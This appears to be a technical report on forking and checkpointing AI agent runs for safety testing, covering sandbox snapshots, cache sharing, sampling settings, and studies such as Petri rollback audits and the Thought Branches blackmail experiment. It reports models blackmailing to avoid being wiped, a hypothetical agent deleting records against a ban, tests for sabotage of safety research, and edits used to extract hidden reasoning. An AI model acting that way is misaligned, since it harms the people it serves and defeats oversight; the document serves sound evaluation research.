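Testers rarely need the fastest of these. In Wu and colleagues' Terminal-Bench recordings, the median turn lasted 3.34 seconds, so ten turns take about half a minute, and cutting a restore from one second to two milliseconds changes little. How completely a method saves the sandbox and how much memory a hundred copies need matter more. DAPLab's StateFork makes the options easier to compare because it offers the same commands for building, running, saving and restoring a sandbox on Docker, Podman (a similar container program), CRIU, Firecracker, gVisor or Waypoint.

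### Deciding when to save

A tester often finds out only afterwards which moment of a run was interesting, so it helps to have saved many of them. But when Wu and colleagues saved everything after every turn for 96 sandboxes on one server, runs of the coding agent Claude Code took 3.78 times as long, because the dumps competed for the same disks.

Crab saves only after turns that have changed something. It detects these turns by observing the operating system, because they cannot be identified from the agent's commands alone. In the Terminal-Bench recordings, 60% of tool calls ran a shell command, and a command that starts a script may edit files, launch a server or only print a line. Small programs inside the Linux kernel record every file that the sandbox creates, writes, renames or deletes. Crab also checks whether processes have started or ended since the last checkpoint, and uses the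 memory marks described above to check whether a surviving process has written to its memory.

Crab counts only changes that remain at the end of a turn, so a helper process that starts and finishes within the turn does not trigger a checkpoint. Depending on what has changed, Crab saves nothing, the files, the running programs, or both. It saves while the agent is waiting for the model, and holds back the model's response until the checkpoint is finished. 70% to 87% of turns needed no checkpoint, and runs with one crash each took at most 1.9% longer than uninterrupted runs without checkpoints.

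Wu and colleagues checked Crab's decisions about what to save against hand labels for 2,063 turns of one agent. Crab missed none of the 575 turns that changed files or the 99 that changed programs, but it saved files unnecessarily after about 2% of the turns that left them unchanged. Because only 99 turns changed programs, the true miss rate for programs could still be as high as about 3%.

Each restore point combines the latest saved files with the latest saved programs, even if they date from different turns. If turn 3 changed only the programs and turn 4 changed only the files, the restore point after turn 4 uses the programs from turn 3 and the files from turn 4. This is safe because the programs did not change during turn 4. Similarly, if the agent only read files during a turn, the previous snapshot still matches the sandbox, so a tester can fork after that turn by combining the snapshot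 with the conversation through that turn.

### Effects outside the sandbox

A sandbox snapshot doesn't cover machines that the tester doesn't control. If the billing agent emailed customers before the snapshot, restoring the snapshot will not recall the emails. If the agent sends them after the fork, each of a hundred continuations may send its own set. Guo, Chen and colleagues describe an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its corrections. Restoring only the sandbox removes the report but leaves the corrections in place.

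Planarian handles services that offer no checkpoints by recording how to undo each change. Requests to the service pass through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. The prototype does this for databases. When the agent asks to change some rows, the proxy saves the old values, makes the change, and records which rows it affected. These three steps succeed or fail together. To return to an earlier moment, Planarian undoes the changes in reverse order, then restores the files and programs. In 50 database tasks, this added 3% to the total time.

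Planarian assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, and it rejects any request it can't undo, including irreversible actions that a tester may want to study. Undoing works only for continuations that run one after another, because undoing one would disturb any other running at the same time. Planarian therefore cuts a forked sandbox off from the service unless the service can create separate branches itself, as the databases Neon and Dolt can. Planarian also does not roll back the conversation, so that the agent can learn from its failed attempts. A tester has to restore the old conversation as well, or the agent will remember the previous continuation.

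As future work, Wang and Zheng suggest holding back outgoing actions until a branch is accepted, and discarding them otherwise. This could work for an email, but not for a request whose answer the agent needs to continue. For most tests, it is probably simplest to run a substitute for the service inside the sandbox, so that the snapshot includes it. Because the substitute is a running program, saving only the sandbox's files may not capture its state.

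If a sandbox crashes while a command is running, Crab restores the sandbox and issues the command again. This is correct for changes to local files, but a command that had already sent a payment could send a second one. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for running agents with strictly controlled permissions, does not repeat an outside action when a crash leaves it unclear whether the action succeeded. It marks the outcome as unknown instead.

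Restoring a snapshot doesn't reset the clock to the time of the save. If a tester saves a sandbox on Tuesday and restores it on Friday, a command that prints the date will return Friday, while the agent's conversation ends on Tuesday. Login sessions may have expired, and a program that measures elapsed time may report that its work took three days. Some of these differences won't matter, but an agent that has to log in again is no longer in the situation the tester meant to study.

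### What the copies wrongly share

Continuations should share their past and nothing else. A copy of a running program also contains things that ought to differ between copies.

One of these is randomness. Many programs produce "random" numbers from a starting value in memory, so copies produce the same sequence unless something gives them new starting values. Suppose the billing migration processes records in random order, and a particular error appears only in some orders. Either all hundred copies would hit the error or none would, and the tester would underestimate how much outcomes vary. But identical random numbers are useful when the tester wants to change only one thing between two continuations. Restoring only files usually avoids the problem, because the programs start afresh.

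Identifiers can collide in a similar way. Two copies may generate the same temporary name or transaction number, which does no harm as long as they write to separate places. But if both contact the same outside service, it may treat the second request as a duplicate and return the first one's result. The continuations then influence each other through a machine that is outside the snapshot and the tester's control.

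A snapshot copies only one end of an open connection. Dong and colleagues warn that copying a program is safe only if it holds no long-lived connections, and that common software for calling language models does hold them. DeltaBox keeps these connections in a separate program outside the copied one.

Copies also inherit passwords and access keys, so every continuation acts as the same user and may use up a shared quota or change the account for the others. An old snapshot may contain a permission that someone has since withdrawn. In Zhang's design, a fork receives only the permissions that the original still has at the time of the fork, even if the snapshot contains more.

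### What evaluation tools support

The tools that testers commonly use save less than these research systems. Inspect saves only chosen directories of the sandbox. By default it saves just the home directory of the sandbox's user, so packages the agent installed system-wide are missing after a restore. Inspect always leaves out folders named .cache, where many programs keep downloads. It does not save memory, running programs or open connections, and UK AISI expects the agent to cope with their loss.

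Inspect refuses to restore a checkpoint if a saved directory contains certain special files, including programs that run with their owner's permissions instead of the user's. This affects security tests in particular, because an agent trying to gain administrator rights might build such a program in its home directory, which would make the run impossible to resume.

A tester can set Inspect to keep its crash-recovery checkpoints after a successful run. However, UK AISI's documentation describes no way to choose an earlier checkpoint or start many continuations from one, so the tester would have to build this.

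METR, which measures how well AI agents do long tasks, builds on Inspect's checkpoints in its evaluation platform, Hawk. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, checkpointing is off by default. Once a user turns it on, Hawk takes a checkpoint every ten minutes, but it saves sandbox files only if the task lists the directories to include. A run without such a list would resume with its full conversation and a fresh sandbox, the combination that solved 6% and 28% of tasks in Wu and colleagues' first experiment. An agent without checkpoint support produces no checkpoints and no error, so METR advises users to try a short run first. Hawk does not store access keys, so users must supply them again when they resume.

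Hawk does allow one use that resembles forking. If the scoring program crashes after the agent has finished, the user can fix it and resume from the saved end of the run without rerunning the agent. The agent and the list of saved directories have to stay the same.

Vivaria, METR's older platform, let users start several copies of an agent in one container with different settings or prompts, a feature called agent branches. METR's *Glossary* explains that the copies were not supposed to interact, but could by writing files that the others might read. METR therefore used the feature only for elicitation research, which looks for the prompts and settings that bring out an agent's best performance, and gave every agent a separate container in its actual evaluations.

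## How are the conversation and the model's computation on it reused?

Restoring the sandbox restores the agent's computer, but to continue as it would have in the original run, the model also needs the prefix, meaning everything in its context before the fork. The harness already has most of the prefix as text, but commercial providers withhold the model's reasoning. The model also has to process the whole prefix before it can write anything new. This takes a lot of computation for a 200,000-token prefix, so servers store the results and reuse them across many continuations.

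### What the prefix contains

The prefix contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, such as the billing agent's ban on deleting records), tool descriptions, messages, tool results, and the reasoning the model writes for itself before answering or between tool calls. The harness has everything except the reasoning in readable form, so it can save those parts exactly. It also has to save some settings. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the effort level, which controls how much work a Claude model puts into a response, becomes part of the prompt, so restoring the messages with a different effort level changes the prefix. The exact model version matters too. UK AISI's *Caching* warns that a name such as gpt-5.5 may later point to a newer version, so a tester who plans to return to a saved state after some months should record a dated version name.

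A tester who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) can save the reasoning as ordinary text. The tester can also fork halfway through a message, because the sandbox doesn't change until the harness executes the tool calls. For example, the model could write "The quickest way to free space is", and the tester could start a hundred continuations from those words. Claude models since version 4.6 reject requests that end in a half-written model message.

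### Reasoning that testers can copy but not read

Anthropic returns reasoning in "thinking blocks". Each block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning and, if the developer requests it, a summary written by a different model. To continue a conversation, the harness sends the blocks back unchanged and Anthropic's server decrypts them, so a plain fork works. No setting returns the original text, so the tester can read at most a summary of what the agent was considering when the disk filled up.

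OpenAI's 2025 guide for o3 and o4-mini, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, describes a similar arrangement. The harness can refer to reasoning by an ID while OpenAI stores the text, or it can request an encrypted copy to keep. OpenAI's current reference still lists the encrypted option. The encrypted copy is safer for a saved state because an ID is useful only as long as OpenAI keeps the item.

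The model may not see its saved reasoning again when a run continues. Older Claude models keep only the reasoning since the last user message, not counting tool results, so an agent that has worked for hours on a single instruction still has all of its reasoning. But if the tester forks the run by adding a user message, such as a colleague's note that the old records have a backup, these models lose all the earlier reasoning. If the agent then deletes the records more often in continuations with the note than in those without it, the tester can't tell whether the note or the missing reasoning caused the difference. Putting the note in a tool result, such as an email that the agent reads, avoids the problem. Newer Claude models keep all earlier reasoning by default.

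It is unclear how much losing the reasoning affects an agent's behaviour. OpenAI found that keeping reasoning during tool use improved results on SWE-bench by about 3%, but SWE-bench measures success at fixing bugs, not whether an agent asks for permission.

Anthropic has also begun to check that nothing before a thinking block has changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives the reason as distillation, meaning the use of one model's output to train another without permission. People had edited earlier messages to get Claude to print its hidden reasoning. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other recent models. Anthropic's guide for developers lists which changes pass:

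| Change at the fork | Saved reasoning |
| --- | --- |
| Add messages at the end | Valid |
| Change the effort level or the output limit | Valid |
| Remove the oldest reasoning | The rest stays valid |
| Edit, reorder or delete an earlier message | Invalid after the change |
| Change the system prompt | Invalid |
| Add, remove or edit an ordinary tool | Invalid |
| Link to an image whose content has since changed | Invalid after the link |

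This rules out some useful experiments. Suppose the tester wants to know whether the ban on deleting records has any effect, and removes it from the system prompt in half of the continuations. Anthropic's server rejects those requests by default. The tester can ask it to drop the invalid reasoning instead, but then the two halves differ in their reasoning as well as in the ban. Removing the reasoning from both halves fixes this. The tester could also leave the system prompt unchanged and append a system message that lifts the ban, but an agent that had a ban for five hours and then lost it isn't in the same situation as one that never had it.

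Anthropic's server can also drop reasoning without returning an error. It does this by default when a tester submits requests as a batch and some of the reasoning is invalid. On four recent models, it also does this when someone sends a thinking block from an account that isn't linked to the one that created it. An outside group repeating a published test from a shared saved state could therefore be testing an agent that had lost its reasoning. The server can list the dropped blocks in its response if the tester turns this option on.

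### When the provider shortens the conversation

Some providers can shorten a long conversation on their own servers, so the model reads something different from what the harness has stored. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text once the context passes a set size. The harness's copy still contains the full results, so a tester reading it might think the agent ignored a warning in an early log, when the warning was no longer in its context.

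Compaction can also happen on the server, where Claude writes the summary, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*. If a tester forks just before compaction, each continuation presumably gets its own summary, and some summaries may omit the ban on deleting records. If the tester forks just after, all continuations share one summary. To measure how often compaction loses the ban, a tester should fork before it. To study what an agent does without the ban, the tester should fork after a summary that omits it.

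### What a key-value cache stores

Language models process text in a series of layers. In each layer, the model calculates three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query *q* with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then takes a weighted average of their values:

```
output  =  Σ w_i v_i
w_i     =  exp( q·k_i / √d )  /  Σ_j exp( q·k_j / √d )
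```

Here *k_i* and *v_i* are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the length of the key. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large weight, so its value contributes more to the output. This operation is called attention, and each layer performs it several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text never changes them. A server can therefore calculate them once and keep them in a key-value cache. For every new token, the model then processes only that token and reads the earlier keys and values from memory, instead of processing all 200,000 earlier tokens again.

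With ordinary attention, the cache takes up this much space for each token:

```
bytes per token  =  2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number
```

The 2 stands for one key and one value, the head dimension is the length of each, and each number usually takes 2 bytes. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from 2025, has 94 layers and 4 key-value heads with a dimension of 128. Its cache therefore takes 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes per token, or about 38.5 GB for 200,000 tokens.

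A smaller model can need a larger cache. PSRL's *KV Cache Management*, the documentation of a project that runs models on several servers, uses the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. When every head has its own keys and values, the number of heads times the head dimension equals the width, so this model needs 524,288 bytes per token, or about 105 GB for 200,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B needs less because every 16 query heads share one key-value head. Without this sharing, its cache would be 16 times larger, about 616 GB.

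Some models replace part of the attention with a running state of fixed size, which the model overwrites at each token. A server can cut a key-value cache back to any earlier token, but it can't do this with a running state. To fork a conversation on such a model without reprocessing earlier tokens, the server must have saved the state at the exact point of the fork.

### How continuations share one cache

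Suppose a tester runs Qwen3-235B and wants a hundred continuations from a prefix of 200,005 tokens. With a separate cache for each, the prefix alone would take up nearly 4,000 GB.

vLLM, widely used open-source software for running models, introduced a way to avoid this in 2023. It divides the cache into small blocks, here of 16 tokens each, and keeps a table for each continuation that lists its blocks. The server processes the prefix once and stores it in 12,500 full blocks and one block with five tokens. When the tester asks for a hundred versions of the next message, all hundred tables point to the same blocks, and the server records how many tables use each one. The first new token of a continuation belongs in the partly filled block. Since other continuations still use that block, vLLM copies it and writes to the copy. This is copy-on-write, as in the file systems of the previous section,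 and it never needs to copy the 12,500 full blocks.

After each of the hundred continuations makes its tool calls, its harness sends the whole conversation back with the results as a separate request. To reuse the cache, the server must find the stored text that each request begins with. SGLang, also from 2023, does this with a radix tree, a branching structure in which each path from the root represents a sequence of tokens. The server follows a request down the tree for as long as the tokens match, reuses the cache up to that point, and processes only the rest. In this example, all hundred requests share their first 200,005 tokens and then branch. When memory runs short, SGLang discards the ends of unused branches first, so the shared part stays cached longest.

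If each continuation adds 10,000 tokens over its ten turns, it needs about 1.9 GB of its own. The hundred continuations and the shared prefix together take about 231 GB, compared with about 4,040 GB without sharing.

The match has to begin at the first token, because each key and value depends on all the tokens before it. NVIDIA's *Replaying Agentic Coding Sessions with Weka Traces* describes a benchmark that deliberately prevents reuse by putting a short unique code at the start of each replayed session. A harness that writes the current time at the top of the system prompt prevents reuse by accident. The benchmark also shows that forks are common in ordinary use. Its software recognises a fork in recorded coding sessions when a request shares only the beginning of an earlier conversation and that conversation also continues separately.

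A cache is only useful on the server that holds it. According to the PSRL documentation, when a request moves to another server, for example to balance the load, the new server must process the whole conversation again unless the system transfers the cache. If a tester spreads a hundred continuations over ten servers, the servers may therefore process the same prefix ten times. To avoid this, PSRL uses LMCache (2025) to transfer caches, and PTStore (2026) replicates cached prefixes across servers.

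*ForkKV* (2026) lets agents share part of a cache when they run on different fine-tuned versions of one model. Each version adds a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, that changes the keys and values, so ordinary sharing doesn't work. ForkKV splits the cache into a large part that all versions share and a small part for each agent. A new agent reuses the shared part and needs new memory only for its own. This could help a tester compare several fine-tuned versions from one saved state, but they would need to check the results against runs with separate caches, because an adapter in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

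On a commercial interface, the provider manages the cache, but the tester can still see whether it works. UK AISI's Inspect reports input tokens read from the cache separately from other input tokens. In its example, 11,442 of 13,175 input tokens came from the cache.

### Does the cache change what the model does?

In principle, reusing the cache doesn't change the model's behavior. The keys and values depend only on the text and the model's weights, so the model assigns the same probabilities to the next token whether the server reads them from memory or calculates them again. Chance enters afterwards, when the server draws a token from those probabilities. In the notation of the first section, the cache reduces the computation needed for π( · | h) without changing the distribution. Continuations that share a cache are also no more alike than continuations that each process the same prefix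 from scratch, because in both cases they share only the text. The tester therefore doesn't have to save the cache. If the server discards it, the next continuation takes more computation, but the test is still valid.

This assumes that the server stores the cached keys and values at full precision. Some methods compress the cache to save memory, such as KIVI, which stores keys and values at two bits per number. Such compression slightly changes the model's probabilities, so a tester should know whether the server uses it.

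Even an exact cache leaves small numerical differences. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces them to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the hardware splits up its sums. Users can't control how busy the server is, so the differences look random to them.

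Reusing a prefix can have the same effect. Suppose the software adds up tokens in blocks of 32 and a request has 128 tokens. Processing them all at once takes four blocks. If 80 are already cached and the software handles cached and new tokens separately, the 80 take three blocks and the other 48 take two. Adding five partial sums can produce different rounding than adding four.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0, a setting that always picks the most probable token, and got 80 different answers instead of one. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued a sentence about Richard Feynman's birthplace with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With modified software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software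 took 42 seconds for work that standard vLLM did in 26.

The differences can grow in long outputs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the batch size and the number and version of graphics processors all changed models' responses. Reasoning models were affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

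These effects matter little to a tester who samples at an ordinary temperature. The random draw at each token varies the outcomes far more than rounding does, and there is no obvious reason rounding would make an agent more likely to delete records. The effects matter more to a tester who expects to reproduce a particular continuation exactly, but the attempt may fail even with the same saved state and settings.

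### Caches that store whole answers

A response cache, unlike a cache of the model's computation, stores the model's finished answer to a request and returns it when the same request arrives again, without running the model. This saves money when a developer is fixing the program that scores the answers. In a forked test, however, every continuation starts with the same request, so a response cache would give them all the same first answer and defeat the purpose of running many.

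If a tester starts a hundred continuations with a response cache switched on, the model answers the first request and the other 99 continuations get a copy of that answer. All hundred then make the same tool call in identical sandboxes and usually get the same result, so their next requests are identical too. The tester may find that the agent deleted the records in all hundred continuations, or in none, even though the model generated only one of them. If a command prints the time, the continuations may diverge there, but everything before that point is still a single sample.

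Inspect has such a cache, which users can turn on. It treats two requests as the same if their model, messages, tools, settings and epoch all match. The epoch is the number Inspect gives each repeat of a test, so repeats that Inspect starts get separate answers. This protection fails if the user turns off the epoch rule or writes code that starts many continuations within one epoch.

Meridian Labs' *inspect_petri.target* shows how to handle the second case. In Inspect Petri, a testing tool, an auditor model talks to the model under test and can roll the conversation back to try another branch. Two branches from the same point may begin with identical requests, so when Meridian Labs added caching in version 3.0.6, it included each branch's position in the cache key. The first branch from the original conversation has position 0, and the second branch from that branch has position 0.1. Sibling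 branches get separate answers, but rerunning the whole audit returns the stored ones. A tester who wants more samples has to clear the cache or change the key.

A response cache can also sit between the tester and the provider. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes a gateway that can return stored answers to identical requests. The gateway company Zuplo offers a cache that also matches similar conversations, by default those with a similarity score of at least 0.8. Suppose two groups of continuations differ only in whether a colleague writes that the records "may" or "may not" be deleted. Their conversations could easily score above 0.8, so one group might get the other's answers. Testers can catch most such problems by comparing the continuations' first messages, where several long messages that match word for word are a strong warning sign of caching.

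### Temperature and random seeds

A tester can also lose the variation between continuations through the sampling settings. Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours probable tokens. At temperature *T*, a token with probability *p* at temperature 1 gets a probability proportional to *p* to the power 1/*T*. Suppose the billing agent's decision comes down to one token, with a 70% chance of asking and a 30% chance of deleting:

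| Temperature | Asks | Deletes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature 0, a tester would find no deletions in a hundred continuations and might conclude that the agent is safe, although users who run it at temperature 1 would see deletions in 30% of such cases. The 80 different answers in Thinking Machines' experiment came from rounding, so they don't show how probable each answer is. The continuations should therefore use the temperature at which people will run the agent. Testers can't choose the temperature on recent Claude models, because Anthropic rejects any value other than the default.

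Continuations can also repeat each other, as copied programs can, because the server picks tokens using random numbers generated from a seed. Continuations with the same prefix and seed produce the same first message even at temperature 1, unless rounding differences change a token. A tester who sets a seed to make a test repeatable should give each continuation a different seed and record them all.

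## What have testers learned from forked runs?

Testers have mostly forked conversations. They roll a conversation back to try a different approach, regenerate part of a model's reasoning to see what depended on it, or give a model a history it did not write. Fewer studies restore real sandboxes, for example to find the step at which a coding agent lost its chance of success.

### Rolling a conversation back to find misbehaviour

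Petri is open-source software in which one language model tests another. Anthropic released it in October 2025, and Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, now develops it together with a team at UK AISI. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a test goes as follows:

1. The tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario, and gives it to the auditor, the model that conducts the test.
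2. The auditor writes a system prompt for the target (the model under test), describes some tools to it, and sends a first message in the role of a user.
3. The target answers or requests a tool. The auditor then writes the next user message or makes up the result of the tool call.
4. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another. The target's context returns to that point, so it contains no trace of the abandoned branch. The auditor's own context still contains the branch.
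5. The conversation ends when the auditor stops it or when it reaches the turn limit, by default 30. A third model, the judge, then reads all the branches and scores the target from 1 to 10 on such things as deception.

In Meridian Labs' example, the auditor plays a user near the start of a manic episode who has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll back, leave out the savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. If the target now plans the trip, its earlier caution may have been superficial. But the softer message is a more reasonable request, so anyone reading the result has to check which warning signs that message still contained.

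Petri's snapshots are simple because its tools run no real code. The auditor invents every result, so the target's files, databases and colleagues exist only as text in the conversation. A snapshot therefore needs to save only the history h from the first section's pair (e, h), and rolling back to turn 12 means cutting the target's message list after that turn. According to Meridian Labs, since version 3.0.4 Petri also raises an error if the replay of a branch differs from the recorded steps.

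However, the rollback does not reset the auditor, which plays the environment and remembers what happened in the abandoned branch. If the billing agent asked for permission when the disk was nearly full, the auditor might report a completely full disk in the next branch. This is a good way to find a failure, but the branches aren't independent draws from one state, so the share in which the agent deletes the records doesn't estimate how often it would delete them.

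Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that early versions of its auditor seldom used rollback. When a target refused, the auditor kept asking in similar ways or applied more pressure, and the target usually refused again. The earlier refusals stayed in the target's context, which may have made further refusals more likely. The developers changed the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier and more strategic rollbacks. They advise testers to ask for rollback explicitly when a scenario needs it, and still expect the auditor to make poor choices occasionally.

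In Anthropic's first large trial, five auditor models each tested 14 target models on 111 seed instructions, producing 555 conversations per target. Five judges scored each conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results on most measures. Anthropic presents the trial as a pilot, not a benchmark. The scores reflect everything the auditors did, so they don't show how much rollback contributed.

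### Counting results over several branches

Rollback makes it harder to say how often a model did something. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a modified Petri to test whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Their auditor often rolled back after the target had refused or had mentioned that it might be in a test. Suppose the target mentions a test in the first two branches but not in the third. Souly and colleagues report such a case in three ways:

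| Count | What it measures | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last branch | Whether it happened in the final branch | No |
| Any branch | Whether it happened at least once | Yes |
| Average over branches | The share of branches in which it happened | 2/3 |

Souly and colleagues use the last branch to compare their version of Petri with the original, because it shows how well the auditor can find a conversation in which the target expresses no suspicion. It is a biased measure of the target's behavior, since the auditor stops rolling back once it is satisfied with the conversation. They add that the auditor may have failed to notice the target's suspicion in that branch, though they expect this effect to be small with current models.

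Souly and colleagues counted sabotage if it appeared in any branch, which suits a search for rare failures. A grader model flagged some conversations, but human reviewers read a subset and judged all of those to be false alarms. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage in Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The two newest Claude models often refused to help with the research at all.

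Those refusals complicate comparisons between models. A model that refuses more often gets more rollbacks, so it has more chances to misbehave. Counting a run as a failure if any branch contains misbehavior can therefore make a cautious model look worse than one that complied with the first request and did nothing wrong. A fair comparison would require giving each model the same number of branches.

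### Does a stated reason cause the act?

A model's reasoning often contains an explanation for what it does next. If the billing agent writes "I must finish tonight or they will replace me" and then deletes the records, a reader may conclude that fear of replacement caused the deletion. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested a causal claim like this by forking in the middle of the reasoning.

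Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which earlier researchers had seen models resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. It learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m., that only the new technology chief can stop this, and that he is having an affair. They ran four open-weight reasoning models at a temperature of 0.7 and collected 20 reasoning traces from each that ended in blackmail. For each sentence in a trace, they kept everything before it and generated 100 continuations from that point. Another model sorted each outcome into one of six categories, from acceptance of the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

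To see how much a sentence S_i matters, they compared the outcomes when the model wrote it with those when the model wrote something different in its place:

```
importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(outcome | S_i replaced) || p(outcome | S_i kept) ]
```

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (D_KL) is zero when the two outcome distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. This simple comparison gave similar values for every kind of sentence, because a model can omit an idea at one point and write it a few sentences later.

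Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling wherever the idea reappeared until it stayed away, and called the number of interventions this took the sentence's resilience. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four interventions. When they repeated the comparison using only continuations in which the idea never appeared, removing self-preservation changed the outcomes by a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two outcomes, each near 50% probability, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

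The experiment tested whether writing down the survival motive matters, not whether the threat does, because the emails about the 5 p.m. wipe stayed in the prompt of every continuation. A model might respond to the threat without ever writing about it, so the finding doesn't show that the models don't care about survival. All the traces also came from a single scenario and from runs that had ended in blackmail. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and warn that the text may not match what happens inside the model.

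### Resampled and hand-edited reasoning

Researchers had previously tested the effect of reasoning by writing a new sentence into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling, using sentences that might deter the model, such as ones expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. To resample, they generated many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the desired meaning. They also ran a second scenario, in which the model could expose private information as a whistleblower.

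The next table shows how the inserted sentences immediately affected the text around them. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but did not change its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
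| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than sentences inserted from elsewhere. The difference was much clearer in the final rates of blackmail or whistleblowing, which inserted sentences changed very little. Resampled sentences changed these rates more and in a consistent direction, in some cases eliminating the behaviour. The models often ignored an inserted sentence or soon wrote something that overrode it.

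A tester who edits an agent's reasoning by hand and sees no change may therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter. Resampling avoids this, but it can only supply sentences that the model sometimes writes on its own, so it can't show how the billing agent would act on a doubt that it never writes.

In an experiment that Anthropic ran with Petri, the auditor asked a target one of 8,000 true-or-false logic questions, rewrote the target's reasoning to imply the opposite answer, and rolled the conversation back. It then asked the question again with the altered reasoning in place, so that the target only had to fill in the answer. Targets ignored the altered reasoning more often on easy questions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models depend less on written reasoning when a task is easy. But the same objection applies, because models may also find it easier to spot a planted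 mistake in an easy question.

Macar and colleagues also found that removing a cause at the fork doesn't remove its effects. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. For each of 40 questions where the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer, they picked a trace that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and generated 100 continuations. The more of the old reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible.

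If a tester deletes a colleague's message at the fork, and that message seemed to permit deleting old records, the agent's later reasoning may still favour deleting them. The tester would have to fork from before the message to see how the agent behaves without it.

### Finding the step that decided the outcome

A person who reads a failed run can usually point to a mistake, but can't tell whether the run would have succeeded without it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this by forking coding agents at many points of failed runs. For each point they estimated what they call the prefix value:

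```
V(h_t) = Pr[ success | history h_t, the same agent, B − t steps left ]
```

Here B is the step limit, set at 100. A failed run begins with V equal to the agent's normal success rate on the task and ends at V = 0. The largest drop in V between neighbouring steps marks the decisive step.

The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and attempted 150 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each. The testers kept failed runs from the 21 tasks that the agent solved two to six times. On the other tasks it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed, so forking would have revealed little.

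To rebuild a sandbox, the testers started a fresh container and reran the recorded commands. After each step, they compared the output and changed files with the recording, and discarded the run if they found anything beyond harmless differences such as timestamps. Of 94 coding runs, 70 passed, so about a quarter could not be rebuilt faithfully even without network access. The testers also saved the container as a Docker image at regular intervals, which loses little on SWE-bench.

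The testers ran eight continuations from each saved point. Where success rates at two neighbouring points differed by at least 0.25, they ran more at the midpoint, and repeated this until they had narrowed the drop to a single step. They then increased the total to 32 continuations at the point on each side of the largest drop. They also looked for the point of no return, after which they could say with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below 15%, which takes 16 failures in a row to establish. Analysing the 47 failed runs took 15,576 continuations, about 331 per run.

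Shen and colleagues then asked four OpenAI models to read the failed runs and mark the first mistake. The judges marked 162 steps and answered "no mistake" 26 times. For 107 of the 162 labels, the success rate did not drop at the marked step. Only seven labels matched the decisive step, and 43 came after the point of no return. Two of the judges marked a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator flagged only one of the successful runs, but the success rate did not drop at five of the ten steps tested from the annotator's labels.

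The measurements are somewhat noisy. Only 13 of the 47 runs had 32 continuations on both sides of the decisive step. The researchers tested the judges' labels with at least 16 continuations on each side, and with 16, a true drop from 50% to 40% would go undetected about a third of the time. Still, restarting the agent at the measured step raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge labeled lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points.

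The same method would work with misbehaviour in place of success. Suppose the billing agent deletes the records in 5% of continuations from turn 140 and in 60% from turn 141, but the actual deletion comes at turn 150. A monitor that looks for the delete command would flag only turn 150, but a tester would learn more by examining turn 141, when the agent became likely to delete the records.

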